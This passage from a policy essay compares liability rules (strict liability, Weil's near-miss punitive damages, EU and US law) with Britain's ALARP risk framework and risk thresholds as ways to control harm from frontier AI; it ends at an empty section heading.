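So far only the injurer's conduct has mattered, which is realistic for what economists call unilateral accidents, such as a plane crashing into a house, where the victim could have done nothing useful at a reasonable cost. In bilateral accidents, the victim's conduct matters too. Pedestrians have too little financial reason to walk less if drivers pay for every injury to a careful pedestrian, but drivers have too little reason to drive less if they pay nothing when they are careful. Shavell proves that no liability rule can solve both problems, because each party chooses the right level of activity only if it bears the whole loss, and they can't both do so.

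The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more useful to restrain. Shavell notes that the law has tended to impose strict liability where the injurer does something distinctive, such as keeping wild animals, while the victim's activity is "part of what it is to carry on a normal life". Most non-users of AI are in the same position as these victims. A patient is exposed to a break-in by going to the doctor, and nobody wants her to go less often. Shavell also points out in a later paper that people have strong reasons to avoid serious injury even if someone else will pay. That argument is weaker for property damage, because a clinic that expected full compensation might well let its backups lapse.

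Strict liability does not charge the injurer for the victim's precautions, which are central to the burden of adapting. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity worth 100 to the injurer. Her own precautions cost 40, the victim's cost 30 and the expected harm is 50, so the activity makes society worse off by 20. But a strictly liable injurer pays only for her own precautions and the harm, a total of 90, so she goes ahead. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for every break-in would still ignore the hours that thousands of clinics spend keeping attackers out. To correct this, the law would have to charge the developer for those hours as well.

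### Who is cheapest for frontier AI

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to regulators partly on the assumption that developers are best placed to innovate on safety, while regulators have limited expertise and access to information. That assumption is reasonable. The paper also assumes that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. If so, developers may not act without pressure, even when they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A clinic knows some things the developer doesn't, such as which of its computers holds the patient records, but it usually doesn't know what the newest models can do to that computer.

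Action by developers also makes sense on cost, because one company can spread the cost of a safeguard over all its users, whereas each exposed person or organisation has to pay separately for self-protection. In the worked example, adding self-protection to the developer's safeguard was worthwhile only if it cost less than $3 per person, which is too little to pay for an hour of a receptionist's training.

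Self-protection may also help the public less than it helps the person who buys it. If one clinic strengthens its defences, a hacker's AI agents may attack another instead, so some of the harm is moved rather than prevented. Infectious disease has the opposite problem. A person who isolates protects others too but bears the whole burden herself, so too few people will isolate without help or compulsion.

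A third party, such as a clinic's software supplier, can sometimes coordinate protection better than either the developer or the victim. A bank, for example, can delay a suspicious transfer before a grandfather loses his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. Calabresi's test allows for this, so the comparison should include any company between the developer and the victim that could act at lower cost than both.

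#### Harm by third parties

The hacker could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, since by not attacking he would lose only what he hoped to steal. But he may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, and placing the cost on someone who will never pay it achieves little. It is therefore more useful to compare the parties who would respond to a rule.

If the hacker uses a model that the developer hosts, the developer can watch for attacks and close the hacker's account. The developer can then probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost, unless only the deployer sees what the hacker is doing, in which case the deployer probably can. If the hacker has downloaded the model, the developer could have acted only before release. After release, the clinic and its software supplier can probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This doesn't excuse the developer, because a rule based only on the situation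 after release would reward companies for giving up control of their models.

A more serious objection to burdening the developer is that the hacker may switch to another model. If switching is easy, one developer's safeguard may prevent only $10 million of harm instead of $70 million. Because the safeguard costs $20 million, the total cost would then be $110 million, which is worse than doing nothing, and the bystanders could prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. A rule that covers every developer of capable models largely meets this objection, though a rule in one country may not.

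It is easier to decide who should prevent a danger when the people exposed to it can't see or resist it. OpenAI ran the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, and could have confined it for less than it would have cost every agency in the world to prepare for it. For most of its victims, an engineered epidemic is close to a unilateral accident, one that only the injurer can prevent. The developer can very likely prevent that harm at the lowest cost too, unless the safeguard also blocks medical research worth more than the harm it prevents. When attacks use models already in public hands, the people exposed and their suppliers will have to do much of the work of prevention, whoever ought to pay for it.

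### The American exception for common activities

If developers can often prevent harm at the lowest cost and courts can't judge all their decisions, strict liability looks attractive. But American law restricted strict liability long before AI. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. According to Shavell's 2018 paper, the current one sets two main conditions for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of "common usage".

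Blasting with explosives meets both conditions. Courts have also put firework displays, pesticide spraying and the transport of hazardous substances in this category, though not in every case. Driving fails the second condition because a large fraction of the community does it, so an American driver who injures a pedestrian generally owes her nothing unless he was negligent. An activity can count as common even if only one company carries it out, as long as it is pervasive, like supplying gas through pipes or electricity through wires.

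Shavell finds no such exception in any other country. In 1930 France's highest civil court held a department store liable after its delivery truck struck a girl, although nobody could show that the driver was careless. In an English case from the 1990s, a judge wrote that a tannery could not escape strict liability just because its chemical was common in the tanning industry. Shavell traces the American exception to the first Restatement of accident law, published in 1938, and argues that the Restatement's advisers invented the exception instead of finding it in earlier cases.

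Shavell's objection to exempting common activities from strict liability is hard to answer. Whether strict liability would make one blasting company safer doesn't depend on how many other companies blast. The exemption also withholds strict liability where accidents are most frequent. For example, millions of drivers are not strictly liable for injuring cyclists, although someone who keeps a poisonous snake is strictly liable if it bites a neighbour.

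Strict liability is less certain to change how people drive, though supporters of the Dutch and French rules might hope it would. Shavell expects strictly liable drivers to use their phones less, slow down in bad weather and avoid roads with many cyclists. Delivery firms might combine loads or buy vehicles with better cameras. The paper does not test these predictions. Insurance weakens the effect because the insurer pays for the injury, although premiums can restore some of the effect. France's pedestrian death rate has stayed flat, but it might have been higher without the rule.

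The usual defence of the exception is that strict liability would discourage useful activities. Shavell replies that if an activity's proceeds can't cover the harm it causes, it probably wasn't worth doing at that level. This reply is incomplete when the activity benefits people who don't pay for it. In Shavell's example, a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 of benefits that the company can't charge for. The company should face a cost of $4,000, but strict liability makes it pay $5,000, so Shavell would add a $1,000 subsidy. There would be a similar case for subsidising an AI model that helped to cure patients who had never used it, though somebody would have to estimate the benefit.

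For AI, strict liability would depend heavily on how a court described the activity. Using a chatbot is probably common by now, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, which makes training look more like blasting. But a court could compare AI models with gas pipes and call them pervasive. Developers would then gain protection from strict liability by spreading their products quickly, before anyone knew how dangerous they were. A court might also reject strict liability because a model is not dangerous enough, or because a leaked diagnosis is not physical harm.

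Claimants can avoid the exception by suing under product liability instead, but American product liability is less strict than it sounds. A claimant who blames a product's design must show that the design was defective. In many states this means identifying a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used, which is close to proving negligence.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a stronger rule in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, making developers strictly liable for the harm. Strict liability would cover decisions that negligence misses, such as how much to spend on safety research.

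Ordinary strict liability fails for the worst disasters because the developer could never pay for them. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. A developer with only $10 billion to lose faces an expected cost of just $1 million, so it would not buy a $20 million safeguard even if the safeguard removed the whole risk. Schäfer and Schönenberger make the general point that an injurer who expects to pay only a fraction of the harm takes too little care.

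Weil proposes that courts charge developers punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, for near misses, which are smaller accidents that show a catastrophe could have happened. Developers would owe these damages even if they had not acted maliciously or recklessly. Suppose the dangerous model has a 1 in 10 chance of first causing a revealing accident with $5 million of harm. Punitive damages of $1 billion for that accident would give the developer an expected cost of $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. The threat would be credible because the developer could pay $1 billion.

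Economists already see punitive damages as a way to make up for victims who don't sue. If only half of all victims sue, Schäfer and Schönenberger explain, doubling the damages restores the injurer's incentive to take care. Weil extends the idea to disasters after which suing would be pointless.

#### Insolvency, causation and harms beyond compensation

A small developer might still be unable to pay damages, even for a near miss. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. But no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss, and insurers would find it difficult to price smaller losses with so little experience. A safety regulation can require the precaution directly, and it works even on a company with no assets to seize, provided that the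 regulator can stop the company from operating.

Causation may be a bigger obstacle in ordinary cases. Shavell's case for strict liability sets the issue aside, but a real claimant would still have to prove causation, because strict liability only removes the need to prove carelessness. Fagerland's hacker apparently used models from two companies. A clinic suing either company would have to show that that company's model contributed to the break-in, and perhaps that the hacker would have failed without it. The clinic might not even know that an AI agent was involved. The company could also argue that someone else's deliberate crime was the true cause.

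For harms too large to compensate, the proposal depends on a near miss to warn of the danger. Some dangers might produce none, or one that the developer could hide. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened. Judges have no special skill in making that estimate, and small changes in it could change the award by billions of dollars. Regulators would face the same uncertainty, but they could at least ask for evidence before release.

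Weil's idea also faces a difficulty in American constitutional law, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is 200 times. Legislation might help by setting the purpose and size of such awards in advance, but it could not remove the constitutional limit. Weil's idea therefore works better as an argument for a new statute, or for a charge on dangerous releases, than as a prediction of what American courts will do.

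### Liability law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier to sue over AI. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into their own laws. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Anyone who suffers the kinds of damage it covers, whether buyer or bystander, may claim compensation.

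She has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to show that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that would otherwise be too technically difficult to prove. The company can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be valuable for a frontier model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before. The company is not excused merely because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

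The directive would do little for the small clinic. Only individuals can claim, and the damage must be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of property or data that the victim did not use for professional purposes. A patient whose diagnosis leaked could not claim for the loss of privacy alone. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may include some downloadable models.

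In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. Victims whose harm falls outside the product directive therefore depend mostly on their own country's law.

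In the United States, the debate is partly about whether liability should replace regulation. After several AI leaders called for a slowdown, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's September 2026 commentary *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. The commentary doesn't take his side, but it agrees that liability is a key issue, because large technology companies have long left other people to bear costs that their products create. Liability can replace regulation, as Sacks wants, only if people injured by AI systems they didn't use can win in court, which is not yet established in American law.

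Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty model might then be able to sue only the doctor, who is probably not the person who could prevent a fault inside the model at the lowest cost. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

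California's Assembly Bill 316 made a narrower change. Since January 2026, it has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. A 2025 Rhode Island senate bill came closer to Weil's proposal. It would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to non-users if the model did something that would have been wrongful for a person to do, and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it.

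The best-known American court ruling concerns harm to a user. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and accepted that the chatbot app was a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

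A case about a non-user would test the law more directly. In August 2025, a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. If the allegations are true, Adams could hardly have protected herself, because she could not see her son's conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate would still have to show that a product defect or the companies' carelessness, and not only her son's illness, led to her death.

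## The British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable

Under Learned Hand's formula, a company may omit a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent. The ALARP rule in British safety law, which grew out of a death in a coal mine, is stricter. It requires a company to take the precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and to do so before anyone gets hurt.

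### From a coal mine to the 1974 Act

The side of an underground passage fell on a miner named Edwards and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to keep such passages secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that propping up all of them would be too expensive.

The Court of Appeal found for the widow in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Under a further passage, which the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2019) quotes in its guide to the subject, the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

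Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 protects employees. Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people to risks to their health or safety. This covers both customers and the rest of the public, so someone on a fairground ride has the same protection as someone walking past it.

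A company can break section 3 without hurting anyone. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over bacteria that can cause legionnaires' disease in its cooling system. The prosecution did not have to show that anyone had breathed the bacteria in. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore tells its inspectors to treat any reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm as a risk.

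The prosecution must first show that the company exposed people to a risk. Section 40 then makes the company prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the accused usually knows best what it could have done.

Section 3 thus puts the burden of adapting on whoever runs the business, and section 40 adds the burden of proof. Neither section compensates the victim. Under section 47, nobody can sue for a breach of these general duties, so an injured neighbour must rely on negligence or another law, and any fine goes to the state. The neighbour also bears the remaining risk, because the company need not remove a risk when doing so is not reasonably practicable.

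For most businesses, the burden of proof matters only if they are prosecuted. Operators of nuclear plants and the largest chemical sites have to argue beforehand that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable, in a safety case or similar report that the regulator examines.

### Three zones of risk

The Act contains no numbers. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended a public account of how much risk such plants posed and how much was tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, responded in 1988 with a framework for nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) applied it to other industries. The framework has three zones:

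| Zone | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The company must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The company must take every reasonably practicable precaution and review the risk periodically |
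| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE usually asks for nothing more, though the legal duty still applies |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", when people live with it for the sake of some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under control. The upper limits protect each person regardless of the total benefit, much as Hansson and the contractualists would want. Below those limits, costs and benefits count for more. The limit for the public is ten times as strict as the limit for workers because someone else imposes the risk on the public. An earlier section covers the moral basis for this distinction.

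The public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is still a high risk. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, so a member of the public at the limit would face about twice a construction worker's risk. About 1 in 50,000 Americans dies as a pedestrian each year. HSE acknowledges that its limits "rarely bite", because they reflect the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. The ALARP duty, which applies below the limits, therefore constrains most industries more than the limits do.

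HSE also describes the figures as guidelines that it may adapt, and an average can hide a higher risk to some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public each year, which is within the broadly acceptable zone. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the danger fell on their tenants, many of them young.

A few hazards need no calculation. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because it vaporises easily and employers could hardly keep workers from breathing it.

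The 2001 figures remain HSE's policy, and HSE states that the framework and its principles "have not altered". HSE is reviewing the separate guidelines for inspectors on how to judge ALARP, some of which date from 2001, but does not intend to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish a hundred separate deaths from one disaster that kills a hundred people, so HSE also has a criterion for societal risk. At a single major industrial site, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

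Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of being killed by it. On average, one neighbour will die every ten years. If every fatal accident kills exactly 50 people, such an accident will happen about once in 500 years. Each neighbour's risk is just within the individual limit, but the plant exceeds the societal limit tenfold.

Engineers show societal risk on an FN-curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales are usually logarithmic. HSE's criterion is a single point on this graph. To judge accidents of other sizes, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, draws a line with a slope of −1 through it. F multiplied by N is then always 0.01:

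| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 |

With a steeper line, one accident that kills 100 people would count as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Many people feel that way about disasters, but according to HSE's guidance, researchers have questioned building this aversion into the mathematics.

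The point comes from Canvey Island, a town on the Thames surrounded by oil and gas installations. HSE studied the danger to residents, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. The criterion therefore has the same weakness as Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from what people already live with. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

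The criterion was also weaker in practice than it looks. According to the COMAH guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, though operators were meant to take cheaper measures voluntarily. HSE has since withdrawn that guidance.

### How much a company must spend

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that inspectors can settle the great majority of cases without a calculation, by looking at established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a dangerous machine. A company has to meet that standard whatever its own estimate of the risk, so it cannot remove the guard even if it uses the machine for only ten minutes a day.

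Where good practice does not settle the matter, the COMAH guidance reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, expresses gross disproportion as a formula. A company may reject a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

Take the chemical plant again, but suppose that its accidents kill only one or two people at a time, so the societal criterion does not decide the matter. A new containment system would cut each neighbour's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 and would last 25 years. The calculation has three steps:

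1. Each neighbour's risk falls by 0.0001 − 0.00002 = 0.00008 a year.
2. Across 1,000 neighbours, this prevents 0.08 deaths a year, or two deaths in 25 years.
3. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, so the benefit is about £4.5 million.

About three-quarters of HSE's value is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. The amount the company must spend then depends on the disproportion factor. HSE lists rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987:

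| Situation | Factor | Highest spending required |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | 1 | £4.5 million |
| Low risk to the public | 2 | £9.1 million |
| Risk to workers | Up to 3 | £13.6 million |
| High risk to the public | 10 | £45.3 million |

The neighbours' risk starts at the top of the tolerable zone, so a factor near 10 seems right. The company would have to install the system even if it cost £40 million. It could subtract any savings, such as less damage to its own plant, but regulators would not consider whether this particular company could afford the system.

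HSE would also discount later benefits, at an effective rate of 1.5 per cent a year for health and safety. That lowers the benefit to about £3.8 million and the highest spending to about £38 million. The choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 affects the highest spending far more than discounting does.

The safer the plant already is, the less the company has to spend on reducing the remaining risk. Suppose a second system would cut that risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in a million. It would prevent about half a death in 25 years, worth about £1.1 million without discounting. The company would have to spend up to £2.2 million with a factor of 2, or up to £10.8 million with a factor of 10. The right factor is somewhere between 2 and 10.

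### Cost-benefit analysis, Dutch limits and the French comparison

An economist might object that the gross disproportion test saves fewer lives than the same money could save elsewhere. At a factor of 10, the company may spend over £22 million to prevent one death. If measures elsewhere could prevent a death for £2.3 million, the same £45 million would prevent 20 deaths instead of two. This objection is strong when a government divides a fixed budget between hospitals and roads, but weaker against a private company, because money the company saves on containment goes to its owners or customers and not to preventing deaths elsewhere. The neighbours can also object to facing a high risk so that other people can have cheaper chemicals.

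Dutch law relies more on fixed limits. At homes and other vulnerable buildings around hazardous sites, the yearly chance that an accident kills a person who is always present and unprotected must not exceed 1 in a million. That is a hundred times stricter than Britain's public limit. A fixed limit gives neighbours something definite to rely on, but alone it gives a company that has met it no reason to reduce the risk further. European law on major hazards partly addresses this by requiring operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents.

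For accidents with many deaths, Dutch authorities long used a guide value with a steeper line, on which the tolerable frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. At 50 deaths, it allowed 1 accident in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's criterion. But local authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons. Since 2024, Dutch planning law has relied more on mapping the areas that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach.

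Under French law, a new metro or tram line must be, on the whole, at least as safe as comparable systems already in service. This principle is called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*). In 2021 France extended it to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles, and included the safety of third parties. The rule doesn't require putting a monetary value on a life, and those introducing a new system must prove that it is safe enough. But the rule accepts whatever risk the old system imposed, and it gives little guidance when nothing comparable exists. Because it tests overall safety, it might also allow a shuttle that is more dangerous to pedestrians if it protects its passengers better.

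The rules can disagree about the same plant. The French principle does not actually apply to chemical works, but the table supposes that it does, and that the containment system costs £20 million:

| Rule | Must the company install the system? | Is the plant then safe enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | No, because it costs more than £4.5 million | Yes, even without it |
| ALARP, with a factor of 10 | Yes, because it costs less than £45.3 million | Yes, if no other reasonable measure remains |
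| Dutch limit at homes | Yes, or make some larger change | No, because the risk is still 20 times the limit |
| French comparison, if similar plants impose 1 in 20,000 | Yes, or find another way to match them | Yes, because the risk is now lower than theirs |

ALARP is the only one of these rules that combines an upper limit with a continuing duty to improve. It is also the hardest to apply consistently, because two inspectors can choose different factors.

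### Keeping houses away from chemical plants

ALARP applies to whoever creates the danger, but under planning law the danger can also limit what other people build nearby. When someone wants to build houses near a hazardous site, the local council asks HSE for advice. Under the 2001 criteria, HSE advises against significant housing where the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, and does not object below 1 in a million. Between those figures, it looks more closely at the size of the development and who would live there.

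HSE now maps three zones around each site and sorts proposed buildings by how many people would use them and how vulnerable those people would be. It advises against a small housing estate in the inner zone, a school in the inner or middle zone, and a large stadium in any of the three. The council makes the final decision and can reject the advice.

HSE's threshold for advising against new houses is a tenth of the highest risk that existing residents may face. HSE sets it lower because refusing permission for new houses is fairly cheap, whereas protecting or moving people who already live there may be very expensive. In the example, if the 1,000 neighbours lived in 400 houses worth £300,000 each, buying all the houses would cost £120 million, far more than the rule would require even with a factor of 10.

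The planning rule therefore restricts the people who would otherwise have become exposed to the risk. The landowner can't build and would-be residents must live elsewhere, while the factory keeps operating. Coase would not find this odd, since keeping people away may well be the cheapest way to prevent the harm. But the factory also gains a safety zone on land it has not bought. Under Morgan-Knapp's approach, the factory should probably pay the landowner for the loss.

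Keeping people away can also reduce how much the factory must spend on safety under ALARP. With 100 neighbours instead of 1,000, the benefit of the containment system would fall to about £450,000. Even at a factor of 10, the factory would have to spend only £4.5 million, so a £20 million system would no longer be reasonably practicable. Planners should probably not treat this as a failure, because far fewer people would be in danger. The remaining neighbours might disagree, since each would face the same risk as before.

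France has gone further and made existing residents adapt. After an explosion at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse killed about 30 people in 2001, a 2003 law allowed the state to expropriate the most exposed homes and to require other owners to strengthen theirs, for example with safer windows. Residents therefore do much of the adapting, but the state, the companies and local authorities together pay up to 90 per cent of the cost of the required work on homes.

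Safety zones may not protect people if the predictions behind them are wrong. Planners had allowed offices close to the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, because they assumed the worst likely accident was a large fire. In December 2005 an explosion there injured more than 40 people and cost about £1 billion, by the official inquiry's estimate. Nobody died, largely because it happened at six o'clock on a Sunday morning.

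### Vague thresholds

HSE concedes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and it offers no general formula. The COMAH guidance gave a factor of 1 at the bottom of the tolerable zone and perhaps 10 at the top, but described the path between them as "still unclear".

The legal basis of the test is also less secure than HSE's guidance suggests. *Edwards* was a civil claim for personal injury and predates the 1974 Act, as *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals. In 2011 the Supreme Court described the gross disproportion test as an "unjustified gloss" on the words of an older factory statute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, connects that judgment with the latest reform proposals and expects the proposals to matter well beyond the nuclear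 industry. If the court's view applied generally, a company could reject a measure whose cost was disproportionate but not grossly so, and a factor of 10 would be hard to defend.

The strongest recent criticism is that the rule's vagueness makes companies too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, attributes part of the cost and delay of nuclear projects to risk aversion. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review found that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", pushing risk ever lower even where the benefits are negligible. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) gives the example of ONR's target for public exposure to radiation from nuclear sites, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

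That gap suggests that some expensive precautions achieve very little, though it does not prove that the target is too strict, since background radiation does not justify adding more. Delay also harms people if fossil fuels supply the electricity instead. The ratchet may be partly specific to nuclear power, which the public dreads and inspectors watch closely. A less visible company facing the same vague test might just as easily do too little.

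In March 2026, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and to have experts clarify the terms of the three zones. It aimed to finish the legal change by the end of the year. At the end of September, a think tank found that work on risk definitions was more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

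The United States may drop its version of the principle. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed to remove the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Companies would still have to obey dose limits, but would no longer have to go below them where possible. A health physicist told Brumfiel that the duty had been a fair idea, but people disagreed about what was reasonable.

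### The price of a life and who supplies the evidence

HSE's value of a life starts from what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, and does not measure what any particular person is worth. In 2001 HSE used £1 million, which meant that cutting someone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 was worth about £10 to the average person. Critics object that willingness to pay depends on wealth, and that people give inconsistent answers when asked what they would pay. Using one national average at least stops a company from spending less to protect a poor neighbourhood.

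The value can also depend on the cause of death. In 2001 HSE doubled it for cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid dying that way, though it planned research to check this. HSE says its current figures are considerably uncertain and recommends testing whether changing them would change a decision. It does not allow cost-benefit analysis to be the only argument for an ALARP decision or to undermine good practice.

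A more serious weakness is that the company usually supplies the evidence. It estimates the risk, lists the possible precautions and prices them, and a high price or a low risk estimate can make any precaution look unreasonable. Section 40 is meant to counter this by making the company prove its case. But inspectors can challenge an estimate only if they know enough to see what is wrong with it. The COMAH guidance records that chemical operators were reluctant to carry out full risk assessments because of the time and expense. HSE's specialists had to build their own rough methods to check the results.

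A safety case can also give false assurance. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser caught the errors.

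The British government makes a similar complaint about nuclear safety cases, which it says consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators". It wants shorter ones that operators write and understand themselves. It also wants operators, not regulators, to identify the good practice that applies to them. Shorter safety cases should be easier to check, but letting operators identify good practice would give them still more control over the standard by which regulators judge them.

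When the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the accident will happen and concentrates on its consequences. This stops a company from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. But without a believable probability, nobody can calculate the benefit of a precaution or say when its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. The next section discusses this problem for frontier AI.

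## Whether limits on tolerable risk can be applied to frontier AI

British regulators can limit the risk that a chemical plant imposes on its neighbours because engineers can estimate that risk. Nobody has comparable estimates of the risk that an AI model will help a terrorist make a virus, or that it will escape its developer's control. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies nonetheless promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The promise left them free to choose what to measure, and most decided to measure something other than risk.

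### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known virus, that requires extra safeguards for any model that has it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early case for explicit limits on risk. They also discuss compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, but recommend them only as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

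Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities themselves before release. A model's risk also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well their targets are protected. Governments hold much of that information, if anyone does.

A capability threshold shows only that harm is possible, so it may be too strict if few attackers can get access to the model, or too lax if many can. Two thresholds that look alike may also permit very different levels of risk, so a company could spend heavily on one danger and neglect a worse one. Companies may favor capability thresholds partly because talking only about capabilities lets them avoid saying how many deaths they would accept.

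Koessler and colleagues want developers to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The risk threshold is set first. Modelling how a capability could lead to harm then gives the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to start an epidemic that would kill at least 1,000 people, and that a new model would raise each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model would add about a 1 in 560 chance of such an epidemic each year. To meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 that HSE's inspectors set for chemical sites, safeguards would have to remove about 99.4 per cent of the added risk.

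The company would now have a capability to test for, a target for its filters, and a reason for both. But if 200 people were trying instead of 20, the filters would have to remove 99.94 per cent, and the company has no good way to tell how many people are trying.

### What the British limits would imply

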